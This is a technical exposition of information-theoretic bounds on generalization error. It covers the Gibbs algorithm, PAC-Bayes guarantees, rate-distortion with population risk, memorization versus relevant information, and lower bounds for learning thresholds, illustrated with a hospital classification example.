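L(S;W) is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). The mutual information I(S;W) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of S and W to the product of their marginals, and L(S;W) is the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

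The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the Gibbs formula:

ln P(w|s) = ln Q(w) − β L_s(w) − ln Z_s.

We average both sides over the true joint distribution of S and W, then over a distribution in which W comes from an independent training set, and subtract the second average from the first. The terms ln Q(w) and ln Z_s each depend on only one variable, so their averages are the same in both cases and cancel. The right side is then β times the gap, and the left side is I(S;W) + L(S;W) by the definitions of the two quantities.

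For the fair coin at D = 0.11, β is 2.09, I(S;W) is 0.347 and L(S;W) is 0.469. Their sum divided by β is 0.39, the gap we found directly. The formula holds without a subgaussian condition, even when the examples are not independent. It also implies that a Gibbs learner's gap is never negative.

In the extended paper, *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022) express the gap in terms of how the algorithm's distribution over hypotheses changes when one training example is replaced with a fresh one. For each example, they add the KL divergences in both directions between the old and new distributions, then average over random draws of the data. Summing these averages over all n examples and dividing by 2β gives exactly the gap. A Gibbs learner therefore overfits to the extent that replacing one training example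 would change its distribution over hypotheses.

They also work out the task of estimating the mean of d-dimensional data with variance σ² in each coordinate, with squared distance as the loss and a normal prior of variance σ₀². The gap is

(2dσ²/n) × σ₀²/(σ₀² + 1/(2β)).

As β grows, this approaches 2dσ²/n, the gap of the learner that averages its data. With σ₀² = 1 and β = 1/2, the gap is half that limit. I(S;W) and L(S;W) each depend on the shape of the data distribution, but their sum depends only on its variance.

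Can we do the same for other learners? Perlaza and Zou (2024), in *The Method of Gaps*, use the Gibbs algorithm as a reference point. Writing G_S for the Gibbs distribution on the data set S, their formula amounts to

β × gap = I(S;W) + average KL(P(W)‖G_S) − average KL(P(W|S)‖G_S).

This formula holds for any learner, subject to conditions that keep the divergences well defined, and for any choice of the prior and β inside G_S. If the learner is the Gibbs algorithm itself, the last term is zero and the middle one is L(S;W), so the formula reduces to that of Aminian and colleagues. For other learners, the gap depends on all three terms, so I(S;W) alone does not determine its size. A learner can have a large I(S;W) and still have a small gap if its output distribution on each data set is further from G_S than its average output distribution is.

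Perlaza and Zou say that their formulas do not make the gap easier to compute and do not directly provide new training objectives. Every term is an average over training sets and therefore depends on μ. Some of their other formulas need correction because they assumed that, given the hypothesis, every training example has the same distribution. Perlaza (2026), in *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, gives a counterexample with a learner that weights its two examples differently. The assumption does hold for Gibbs algorithms that use the ordinary training error, because the order of the examples does not affect them. The formula above does not rely on this assumption.

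### Guarantees and the choice of β

The exact formula also leads quickly to a bound that the hospital can compute. Since L(S;W) is never negative, I(S;W) is at most β × gap. Put this into the square-root bound for a loss between 0 and 1, and the gap is at most √(β × gap/(2n)). Squaring and dividing by the gap gives

gap ≤ β/(2n).

Raginsky and colleagues had already proved the β/(2n) bound in 2016 by another method. It is much tighter than the square-root bound without the exact formula. Replacing one patient in the data can change the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(2β/n). Xu and Raginsky deduce from this that I(S;W) ≤ 2β, so the gap is at most √(β/n). With β = 372 and n = 10,000, √(β/n) is 19 percentage points, while β/(2n) is 1.9.

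Aminian and colleagues sharpen the bound to β/(2(1 + C)n) when L(S;W) is at least C times I(S;W). For the fair coin at D = 0.11, this lowers the bound from β/(2n) = 1.05, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, to 0.44. Both bounds grow without limit as β does, although the true gap cannot exceed 1. They are therefore uninformative for empirical risk minimization, which is the limit β → ∞, while the exact formula still applies there.

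A small gap is not enough, because the learner also has to fit. Let w* be the hypothesis with the lowest population risk. For each training set, the Gibbs algorithm minimizes training error plus KL/β, so it does at least as well on that objective as a learner that always outputs w*. That learner has a KL divergence of ln(1/Q(w*)) from the prior, and its average training error is the population risk of w*. Adding the bound on the gap, Xu and Raginsky obtain

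population risk ≤ lowest population risk + (1/β) ln(1/Q(w*)) + β/(2n).

A larger β makes it easier to move away from the prior and find w*, but allows a larger gap. With k hypotheses of equal prior weight, the excess is at most (ln k)/β + β/(2n). This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

β = √(2n ln k), where the excess risk is at most √(2 ln k/n).

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 patients, β is about 372 and the excess risk is at most 0.037. At that β, a rule with 100 more training mistakes than another (one percentage point) gets 2.4% of the other's weight, and a rule with 10 more gets 69%.

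Empirical risk minimization, which has no penalty on information, has a better guarantee: its excess risk is at most √(ln k/(2n)), or 0.019. The factor of two between the guarantees comes from the proof. Banerjee and Montúfar start from an inequality of Tong Zhang that bounds the population risk by training error + KL/β in a single step. For a loss between 0 and 1, using this inequality replaces β/(2n) in the guarantee with β/(8n). The best β is then about 743, and the excess risk is at most 0.019, exactly the same bound as for empirical risk minimization. When the list of rules is finite and there is no reason to prefer any of them, limiting the learner's information does not improve these guarantees.

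The prior can give the Gibbs algorithm an advantage. Xu and Raginsky suggest ranking the hypotheses before seeing the data, giving the i-th a weight of 6/(π²i²), and setting β = √n. If the best hypothesis is i-th on the list, the excess risk is at most (2 ln i + 1)/√n. With 10,000 patients, this bound is 1 percentage point if the hospital ranked the best rule first, 2.4 points if it came second and 5.6 if it came tenth. So it beats the 1.9 points for empirical risk minimization on 1,000 rules only if the hospital ranked the best rule first. But it also works for an infinite list, where a bound based on ln k is infinite.

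If hypotheses have d continuous parameters and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of distance in the parameters, the bound on the excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/4) with a suitable normal prior and β. Even with one parameter, ρ = 1 and a prior centred exactly on the best value, 10,000 examples guarantee only that the excess is at most 15 points.

### A guarantee for the data at hand

The KL penalty began as a stand-in for I(S;W), but it has an advantage of its own, since the hospital can compute it for the one data set it has. This is how PAC-Bayesian bounds use it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the version in Banerjee and Montúfar states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every distribution P over hypotheses satisfies

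population risk ≤ training error + [KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)]/β + β/(8n),

where both risks are averages over P. The terms with δ and n do not depend on P, so the P that minimizes the right-hand side is the Gibbs distribution for the observed data. With equal weights on 1,000 rules, KL(P‖Q) is at most 6.9 nats. At β = 743 the hospital can then be 99% confident that its Gibbs learner's population risk is at most 2.5 points above its training error.

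β must be chosen before the data are seen. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two earlier papers mistakenly tuned β afterwards without adjusting the bound. A bound that may fail with probability δ for each β fails more often if the user can pick among many values. Adding a small term to the bound corrects for this choice. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the Gibbs distribution is also optimal for a tighter, more complicated bound due to Seeger and Langford.

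As the inverse temperature rises from 0 to β, the Gibbs learner's average training error on the given data traces a curve that never goes up. According to *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025), KL(G_s‖Q) is the area between this curve and the horizontal line at its final height. If the error drops at a low inverse temperature, the area is small, because a good share of the prior's weight was already on hypotheses that fit the data. If the error stays high until the inverse temperature is large, the area is large, because the hypotheses that fit are rare under the prior and the Gibbs distribution must be far from the prior to favor them.

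Drawing from the Gibbs distribution is easy for 1,000 rules but hard for a neural network with millions of weights. Langevin dynamics can approximate such a draw by running gradient descent on the training loss while adding random noise to the weights, with variance proportional to 1/β. Under suitable conditions the distribution of the weights converges to the Gibbs distribution, but this can take far longer than networks are trained in practice.

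Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, prove a bound that doesn't require waiting. They start the weights at a random draw from the prior and either confine them to a box or pull them gently towards zero. The KL divergence between the current distribution of the weights and the Gibbs distribution can never increase, a fact related to the second law of thermodynamics. It follows that at any time during training,

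KL(current distribution‖Q) ≤ β × (average loss at the start − average loss now).

So the learner moves at most β nats away from the prior for each unit of training loss it removes. A PAC-Bayesian bound then limits the gap, averaged over the noise, to

√([β × initial loss + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)).

Neither the number of weights nor the length of training appears in the bound. The training loss can also differ from the error the user cares about, which only has to lie between 0 and 1.

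The bound is useful only if the noise is strong enough. Suppose the initial loss is ln 2, as is usual for a two-way classifier that starts by giving both classes equal probability. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 11 percentage points at β = 372 and 59 points at β = 10,000. The second bound is larger than the gap of about 50 points for a classifier that has memorized random labels.

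## Population risk as the constraint

The hospital's real requirement concerns new patients, so the problem it would like to solve is

minimize I(S;W) over all learners P(W|S) with average population risk at most D.

The constraint is now on population risk instead of training error. The training error L_s(w) depends on both the data set and the hypothesis, as a distortion must, but the population risk L_μ(w) depends only on the hypothesis, which makes the problem trivial for a single distribution μ.

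### The collapse for a single distribution

Suppose again that the best allowed rule mislabels 8% of patients. As in the last section, a learner that always outputs this rule uses no information, so it solves the problem for every D of 8% or more. For D below 8%, no learner meets the constraint. The rate–distortion function is therefore zero wherever the constraint can be met. If we penalize information instead of limiting the risk, the same learner minimizes population risk + I(S;W)/β for every β, because no other learner does better on either term.

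*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) makes the same point about a related measure. Accuracy on one distribution does not require the output to carry information about the sample, because a learner can always output that distribution's best hypothesis.

As with training error, the minimization takes μ as given, so the problem is meaningful only if the learner faces more than one possible distribution. We can require the learner to work for every distribution in a class, or put a prior on the distributions and average over them.

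### One learner for a class of distributions

Some distributions are harder than others, so a single limit on population risk would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Limiting the excess risk is more natural. The problem is then to minimize the largest value of I(S;W) over all μ in the class, among learners whose excess risk is at most ε for every such μ. A constant learner no longer meets the constraint unless one hypothesis is within ε of the best for every μ.

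We can solve a small case by hand. The hospital has one record and two rules, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". It knows that 70% of patients belong to one group, but not which. A learner that ignores the record cannot have a population risk below 50% in both cases. Consider instead a learner that picks the rule matching its record with probability 1 − q. It outputs the better rule, which is wrong for 30% of patients, with probability 0.7 − 0.4q, and otherwise outputs the rule that is wrong for 70%. Its population risk is therefore

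0.42 + 0.16q,

whichever group is larger. If the hospital demands a risk of at most 44%, q can be at most 1/8, and the learner then reveals h(0.35) − h(0.125) = 0.27 nats. Swapping the two labels turns one distribution into the other, and mutual information is convex in the learner, so no other learner can meet this limit with a smaller worst case. If the hospital knew which group was larger, it could reach 30% with no information at all.

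Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar (2022), in *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity*, define a general version of this quantity for classes of labelling rules. They consider learners that, given enough examples, reach any desired accuracy with any desired confidence whenever some rule in the class makes no errors. The information complexity of the class is the number of bits that the best such learner's output reveals about its training examples, under the distribution and sample size that make this number largest.

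Nachum and Yehudayoff (2018), in *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning*, describe a similar problem as a game in which the order of moves matters. One player picks a learner, which must fit its training data exactly rather than meet a limit on population risk. The other player, Nature, picks the true labelling rule and the input distribution. The first player then pays Nature I(S;W) coins. If the first player knows the input distribution before picking the learner, the payment is at most of order d ln n for a class of VC dimension d, regardless of the number of possible inputs. If Nature moves last, the payment can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, as the next section explains.

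Nachum and Yehudayoff prove that the order of moves makes no difference if Nature still picks the input distribution but the mutual information is averaged over all labelling rules in the class. They also prove that some learner keeps this average to order d ln n for every input distribution. Their proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because mutual information is convex in the learner and concave in the distribution of the data. The theorem also requires a set of distributions that contains its mixtures, and a mixture of two distributions of independent examples doesn't in general have independent examples, so they prove the result for a larger set that does contain its mixtures.

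### A prior over distributions

Let θ index the possible distributions μ_θ, and give θ a prior distribution. Once θ is drawn from the prior, S consists of n independent draws from μ_θ, and the learner maps S to W. The problem is now to minimize I(S;W) while keeping the population risk, averaged over θ, S and W, at most D. A constant learner has to use the same hypothesis for every θ, so it can no longer match each distribution's best hypothesis.

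Information theorists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to learning. Imagine a thermometer that makes random errors and a transmitter that must compress its readings. The transmitter sees only the readings, but the receiver wants the true temperatures. *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding* (2014) credits Dobrushin and Tsybakov with introducing this setting. They showed that, for long blocks and a limit on average distortion, it is equivalent to ordinary compression of the readings with a modified distortion. In learning, θ corresponds to the true temperature, S to the readings and W to what the receiver ends up with. The modified distortion is

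d*(s,w) = the average of L_θ(w) over the posterior distribution of θ given s.

The distortion d*(s,w) is the risk that someone who had seen s would expect from w. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) gives the same formula for a general distortion and attributes the reduction to Witsenhausen. The reduction works because W depends on θ only through S. Once we know S, learning W gives us no more information about θ, so L_θ(W) and d*(S,W) have the same expectation.

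Unlike the population risk for a fixed μ, d*(s,w) depends on the data set as well as the hypothesis. The theory from the last section therefore applies again. The curve is convex and never increases, and the optimal learner has the form

P(w|s) is proportional to P(w) × exp(−β d*(s,w)).

The posterior expected risk now replaces the training error in the formula. As β grows, the resulting learner approaches the Bayes rule, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest expected risk given the data, whereas the Gibbs algorithm approaches empirical risk minimization. No learner has a lower average risk under the prior than the Bayes rule, so population risk falls along this curve as the information grows. With training error as the distortion and μ fixed, population risk never fell as the information grew.

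P(w) is also easier to obtain. It is still an average over all possible training sets, but their probabilities now come from the prior, which the hospital has chosen. The hospital could therefore run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on its own problem if the number of possible data sets were small enough. But if the prior is wrong, the learner may exceed the risk limit and may use more information than it needs.

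In the two-group example, suppose each group is equally likely to be the larger one. After one ill patient, the posterior probability that most patients are ill is 0.7. The expected risk of "everyone is ill" is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and that of "everyone is healthy" is 0.58. This is Hamming distortion for a fair coin, squeezed into the range from 0.42 to 0.58, so

R(D) = ln 2 − h((D − 0.42)/0.16) for D between 0.42 and 0.5.

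At D = 0.44 the minimum mutual information is 0.32 nats. The optimal learner, with q = 1/8, is the same one we found for the worst case, but there it revealed only 0.27 nats. The extra 0.05 nats are information about which group is larger, which counts only when θ is unknown.

In *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021) reverse the problem by fixing a limit on the information and minimizing the average excess risk. A natural limit is I(θ;S), the information the data contain about the true distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that some learner within this limit has an average excess risk of at most √(I(θ;S)/(2n)). With 1,000 possible distributions, I(θ;S) is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so with data from 10,000 patients its average excess risk is at most 1.9 percentage points.

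Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that I(θ;S) nats are not always enough to match the Bayes rule, even though the data contain no more information than that about θ. This is because a learner cannot always extract the information about θ without also taking some about the particular sample.

### Two kinds of information in a hypothesis

The chain rule for mutual information separates the two kinds. Consider how much W reveals about S and θ together, and expand it in two ways:

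I(S,θ;W) = I(S;W) + I(θ;W|S) = I(θ;W) + I(S;W|θ).

Since W depends on θ only through S, I(θ;W|S) is zero. Therefore

I(S;W) = I(θ;W) + I(S;W|θ).

I(θ;W) is the information the hypothesis W contains about the true distribution θ, and I(S;W|θ), which we can call sampling-noise information, is what W adds about the particular sample S once θ is known. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) explains the second quantity through an observer who knows the full data distribution but hasn't seen the sample. I(S;W|θ) is how much the observer's uncertainty about the sample drops when the observer inspects the model.

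The same split appears under several names. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calls I(S;W|θ) excess memorization, because it excludes the information about θ that a learner needs to be accurate. *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2022) calls the two parts relevant and residual information.

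Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply the split to language models and call the parts generalization and unintended memorization. If the training data include the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its answer, a model that later answers correctly may have stored that example or learned to multiply. Morris and colleagues have only one trained model and one data set, so they cannot average over random draws as the definition requires, and they use description lengths instead. They substitute a large reference model for the true distribution and measure how much the trained model shortens the description of an example when the reference model is already available.

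Only the sampling-noise information limits the generalization gap. For any fixed θ, Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds the gap by √(2σ² I/n), where I is the mutual information between S and W under μ_θ. The average of this mutual information over θ is I(S;W|θ). Because the square root is concave,

average gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W|θ)/n).

The proof of the theorem shows why I(θ;W) does not appear in it. The proof compares W with a hypothesis learned from a separate data set drawn from the same distribution. That hypothesis contains as much information about θ as W does, but it has no generalization gap on S because it was learned without S. Information about the true distribution doesn't make a hypothesis fit one sample from it better than another. The bounds in earlier sections all held μ fixed, so their I(S;W) was entirely sampling-noise information.

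The difference can be large. The earlier learner picks the best of 1,000 rules for 99% of samples. If each rule is equally likely to be the best, I(S;W) over the prior is 6.9 nats, but at most 0.125 nats are sampling-noise information, so the bound on the gap is 0.25 percentage points instead of 1.9. Almost all of the 6.9 nats identify the best rule, which is what the data were collected to find.

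### Estimating a normal mean

A standard estimation problem shows that information, risk and generalization gap need not rise and fall together. The data are n = 100 draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. A hypothesis w is a guess at the mean, and its loss on an example z is (z − w)². The population risk of w is 1 + (w − θ)², so its excess risk is (w − θ)².

First hold θ fixed. Let the learner output the sample mean X̄ plus independent normal noise of variance τ². The sample mean has variance 1/n, so the excess risk is 1/n + τ². The output has variance 1/n + τ² overall and variance τ² once we know the data, which gives

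I(S;W) = ½ ln(1 + 1/(nτ²)).

For the gap, expand the squares in the population risk and the training error. Most terms cancel, and what remains is

gap = 2 × the average of W(X̄ − θ).

The added noise is independent of X̄, so it contributes nothing. The gap is therefore 2/n, twice the variance of X̄, for every τ.

| Noise variance τ² | Excess risk | Information, nats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.02 |
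| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Without noise, the mutual information is infinite because the output determines the sample mean exactly. Adding noise of variance 0.01 reduces the information to 0.35 nats and doubles the excess risk, but it doesn't reduce the gap between training error and population risk, because the noise raises both by the same amount.

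The gap can stay at 0.02 while the information goes to zero because the square-root bound needs a single σ that works for every hypothesis, and squared loss doesn't have one. The only part of the loss that affects the gap is −2(w − θ)(z − θ). For a fixed w, its variance over random examples is 4(w − θ)², which grows as w moves away from θ. With a lot of noise, this variance is typically about 4τ², while the information is about 1/(2nτ²). If we substitute these values for σ² and I in √(2σ² I/n), τ² cancels and the result is again 2/n.

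The gap has a simple meaning in this problem. Differentiating the learner's average output with respect to θ gives n times the average of W(X̄ − θ). Hence

gap = (2/n) × the rate at which the average output changes with θ.

If a learner's output equals θ on average for every θ, its rate is 1 and its gap is exactly 2/n. A learner that throws away half the data and averages the other 50 draws has an excess risk of 0.02 and a gap of 0.02, the same as the learner with noise of variance 0.01, but its mutual information with the data is infinite. A learner that always outputs the same number has a gap of zero, but it is accurate only if θ is near that number.

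Now give θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, review the solution for squared error, which has two steps. The learner computes the posterior mean V of θ given the data, then compresses V as if it were an ordinary source. The average excess risk is the sum of the errors from the two steps. The error of V itself is unavoidable. Here it is 1/101, slightly less than the 1/100 of the sample mean, because the prior helps a little. What is left of the allowed excess risk Δ can go to compression, so the minimum information is

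½ ln[Var(V)/(Δ − 1/101)], with Var(V) = 100/101.

Gastpar and Sula give this expression as an upper bound for any source with that variance, and it is exact when the source is normal. At Δ = 0.02 it equals 2.29 nats. The optimal learner multiplies the sample mean by 0.98 and adds normal noise with a variance of about 0.01.

We can also split the minimum into information about θ and information about the sampling noise. Given W, θ has variance Δ, so the first part is I(θ;W) = ½ ln(1/Δ), and the second is the remainder.

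| Excess risk, Δ | Minimum I(S;W), nats | About θ | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1/101 | infinite | 2.31 | infinite |

The values in the θ column are the lowest possible, because ½ ln(1/Δ) is Shannon's rate–distortion function for θ. Any hypothesis with an average excess risk of 0.02 must contain at least 1.96 nats of information about the true mean. The information about sampling noise is almost zero while the risk limit is loose, but it makes up most of what is added in the last reductions in risk. Lowering the excess risk from 0.02 to 0.01 takes another 2.31 nats, of which only 0.35 are about θ.

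The last row illustrates the failure that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues pointed out. The data contain 2.31 nats of information about θ, but the Bayes rule outputs the exact posterior mean, which reveals an infinite amount about the sample. A learner limited to 2.31 nats in total has an excess risk of at least 0.0197, about twice the minimum.

It is also possible to ask what a hypothesis leaves out. Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, use an identity that, in the notation here, reads

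I(θ;S) = I(S;W) − I(S;W|θ) + I(θ;S|W).

The last term is the additional information that the data provide about θ once the hypothesis is known. At an excess risk of 0.02, the optimal hypothesis keeps 1.96 of the 2.31 nats that the data contain about θ, so this term is 0.35 nats.

The learner with the least information does not have the smallest gap among learners with the same risk. Its average output changes by 0.98 for each unit of θ, so its gap is 0.0196. A learner that multiplies the sample mean by 0.89 and adds no noise has the same average excess risk of 0.02 under the prior and a smaller gap of 0.0178, although its information is infinite.

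With more unknowns, the amount of sampling noise a hypothesis must contain depends on the ratio of examples to unknowns. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab study linear regression with p unknown coefficients and n measurements, and solve for the least residual information at each level of relevant information. If the hypothesis must keep a fixed share of what the data reveal about the coefficients, this minimum rises with n until n is near p, then falls. Beyond that point new measurements are increasingly redundant, which helps the learner tell signal from noise. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab also find that a Gibbs algorithm for regression comes close to the optimum when n is much smaller or much larger than p, and wastes the most information when n equals p.

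### What less information buys at a fixed risk

Minimizing information under a risk limit D doesn't produce a more accurate learner. If loosening the limit would let a learner use less information, the optimal learner's risk equals D. A hospital that wants lower risk must lower D and accept a learner that uses more information. Under a prior, the Bayes rule minimizes average risk without regard to information.

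This is consistent with the last section's use of information as a penalty. There the learner minimized its training error, which can be misleadingly low, and the penalty discouraged it from fitting noise. Here the constraint is on the population risk, which already includes any harm from fitting noise.

The hospital can gain a training error that better predicts performance on new patients. Population risk is training error plus the gap, so if the risk stays at 10%, any reduction in the gap raises the training error by the same amount. A rule with a training error of 9.5% and one with a training error of 2% may both mislabel 10% of new patients. The first is no better for the patients, but its training error is much closer to its population risk. For a bounded loss, a small I(S;W|θ) guarantees that training error and population risk are close. But in the normal-mean example, a learner can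 sharply reduce I(S;W|θ) without bringing them any closer.

A small I(S;W) also allows a short description of the hypothesis. As shown earlier, a sender and receiver who share random numbers can transmit a random hypothesis in little more than I(S;W) bits if both know the learner's overall output distribution. That distribution is unknown when μ is unknown, but a prior supplies one. In the normal example, it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.98. The minimum of 2.29 nats is 3.3 bits, and Li and El Gamal's method needs at most 10.4 bits on average, most of it fixed overhead. The exact sample mean, by contrast, has infinitely many digits. The description length depends on all of I(S;W), including the part about θ, which a receiver who doesn't know θ needs most.

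Less information can also mean more privacy. Suppose someone knows 99 of the 100 values in the normal example and sees the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is the exact sample mean, they can recover the last value by subtraction. If noise of variance 0.01 is added, they learn only ½ ln(1.01) ≈ 0.005 nats about it from the hypothesis. The noise adds 0.01 to the excess risk, but the privacy is worth having even though the gap stays the same.

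Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when rare cases leak a lot, and privacy protection usually has to cover those cases. For example, a patient whose value lies 10 standard deviations from the mean shifts the sample mean by 0.1, as much as the standard deviation of the noise, so the output reveals far more about this patient than about a typical one.

*Privacy Aware Learning* (2012) notes that standard mutual information is a deficient measure of privacy, so it requires the information to be small for every possible distribution of a person's data, or for every distribution in a given set.

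Differential privacy, the usual formal standard, requires that replacing any one record barely change the probabilities of the possible outputs. The parameter ε limits the factor by which they may change, and δ allows a small additional change. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that a suitable constraint on mutual information is equivalent to differential privacy if the set of possible records or the set of possible outputs is finite. Limiting the total I(S;W) is a different requirement. Pradeep and colleagues cite an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy with δ of about 2⁻ⁿ but has roughly n bits of mutual information between its n examples and its output.

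## The case that accurate classifiers must carry information

If every accurate learner for some problem carries a lot of information about its training data, a tight limit on I(S;W) excludes all of them, and minimizing information selects a bad learner. Such problems exist, and some are very simple. For thresholds on a line, the information an accurate learner needs grows without limit as the measurements get finer, although extremely slowly. For data with many rare types of example, it can be a constant fraction of the information in the whole data set.

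### Thresholds on a line

Suppose a blood marker has N possible values, the hospital considers only rules of the form "ill if the reading is at least k", and one of these rules makes no mistakes. This class of rules has VC dimension 1, so it is easy to learn however large N is. Records from fewer than 50 patients are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any rule in the class that fits them perfectly has an error below 25%.

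A learner is proper if it always outputs a rule from the class. It is consistent if its output makes no errors on the training data whenever some rule in the class makes none. Bassily and colleagues proved that for every proper and consistent learner there is a distribution of patients under which I(S;W) is at least of order

(log log N)/n² bits.

The proof uses samples in which all but two patients have the lowest reading and are healthy. Of the other two, one is healthy with reading i and one is ill with a higher reading j. The learner must put its threshold above i and no higher than j. For a deterministic learner, an N × N table holds this threshold in cells (i, j) and (j, i), and holds i in the i-th diagonal cell.

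If N = 2^k, some row or column of this table contains at least k + 1 different numbers. The top-left quarter of the table covers the lower half of the readings, so by induction it has a row with k different numbers, all from the lower half. The bottom-right quarter has a column with k different numbers, all from the upper half. The number in the cell where this row and column cross is new to the column if it is from the lower half, and new to the row if it is from the upper half, so one of them has k + 1 different numbers.

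So for some reading r, we can hold r fixed and vary the other reading over about (log₂ N)/2 values, each of which leads the learner to a different threshold. If we choose a distribution that makes these values equally likely, the output identifies which one occurred, and that takes about log log N bits. The factor 1/n² is approximately the probability that a sample has the required form, with the two informative patients in the last two places. For randomized learners, the same induction works with probability distributions in the cells instead of numbers.

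Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed the factor 1/n². They showed that shuffling the examples before learning never increases I(S;W), so a learner designed to reveal little can ignore their order. The two informative patients can then be anywhere in the sample, and the probability that both appear does not shrink as n grows.

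The bound log log N is also nearly attainable. Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that picks a random threshold consistent with the data reveals at most log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits. Its output reveals, roughly, only the order of magnitude of the interval between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one, which has about log₂ N possible values.

The theorem is a real obstacle only for idealized readings with unlimited precision, where I(S;W) has no upper limit and the VC bound is unaffected. If a machine reports readings as 64-bit numbers, log₂ log₂ N is 6, so the random learner reveals at most 7 bits, or 4.9 nats. With 10,000 patients, the mutual information bound then limits the learner's gap to 1.6 percentage points. For the mutual information bound to become useless, log₂ N would need more than 8,600 digits.

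A learner must reveal more information to learn several thresholds than to learn one. Suppose the hospital tests for d diseases, each with its own marker and threshold, and each record reports one marker. This class has VC dimension d. Nachum and colleagues prove that a proper and consistent learner must, in the worst case, reveal at least on the order of d log log(N/d) bits, where N now counts the possible readings of all the markers together. A learner might use the records for one disease when it chooses the threshold for another, but they show that the total information revealed is still at least the sum of what each threshold reveals about its own records, given only the number of those records.

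### Learners that may output any classifier

These bounds don't apply to learners that make a few training errors or output classifiers that aren't thresholds, but *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves a result that does. It covers any learner that achieves an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence from any fixed number n of examples. For each such learner, if the set of readings is large enough, some data distribution makes the KL divergence of the learner's output from every reference distribution as large as we like, with a probability of at least about 5%. The reference distribution can be the learner's own average output P(W). The average divergence is then I(S;W), so the mutual information is unbounded too.

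Livni and Moran fix the learner first and then choose a distribution that is hard for it. The usual approach, finding one distribution that is hard for every learner, fails here because a learner that knows how the readings are distributed needs little information, as we will see. To construct the distribution, they use Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics that studies the regular patterns found in any sufficiently large structure. It gives them a large subset of the readings on which the learner's prediction for a new reading depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the training examples and on where the new reading falls among them, rather than on the actual values.

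If readings are drawn uniformly from this subset and the true threshold is in the middle, an accurate learner must predict "ill" with probability near 0 for low readings and near 1 for high ones. That probability can change noticeably only at a training example, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at one of them. The jump moves when that example moves, so the output reveals where the example lies within a very large set.

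Because the result is this general, its bound is very weak. It grows with N only through a logarithm taken more than n times. For 64-bit readings, taking the base-2 logarithm four times leaves only 1.4. The theorem proves that no accurate learning algorithm can keep the information bounded on an infinite line, but it doesn't require a noticeable amount of information for any measurement a hospital could make.

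### Where little information is enough

If the hospital knows how readings are distributed among its patients, it can put candidate thresholds at the percentiles. For any threshold, one of these about 100 candidates then agrees with it on at least 99% of patients, so ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats are enough for that accuracy, whatever N is.

Bassily and colleagues use similar lists to prove the bound of order d ln n from the last section. The bound holds for any class of VC dimension d when the learner knows the input distribution. Their proper, consistent learner starts with a list of at most (4e²(n+1))^d rules, chosen so that every rule in the class disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction 1/(n+1) of patients. It outputs a rule from the list that fits the data. If none fits, it tries a second list that allows disagreement on at most a fraction 1/(n+1)² of patients, and so on. It almost always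 stops by the second list. Xu and Raginsky's data-splitting argument is similar, but it uses half of the data in place of the known distribution.

The thresholds for which a learner reveals many bits are also rare. Nachum and Yehudayoff prove a stronger result for learners that may mislabel a fraction ε of their training data. Some learner reveals O(d log(2/ε)) bits on average over the rules in the class, for every distribution of patients and any number of examples. It can reveal more than twice that average for at most half of the rules. However, the learner has to assume how likely each rule is. If the true probability of every rule is at most C times the assumed one, the average rises at most C-fold, but moving a little probability to one rule for which the learner reveals many bits can raise the average a great deal.

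For some classes, a learner can reveal little about its data for every rule and every distribution. One such class consists of the rules "ill only if the reading is exactly k". It also has VC dimension 1, but Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that picks at random among the rules that fit its data reveals at most 2 bits about that data, as long as n is at most N/2.

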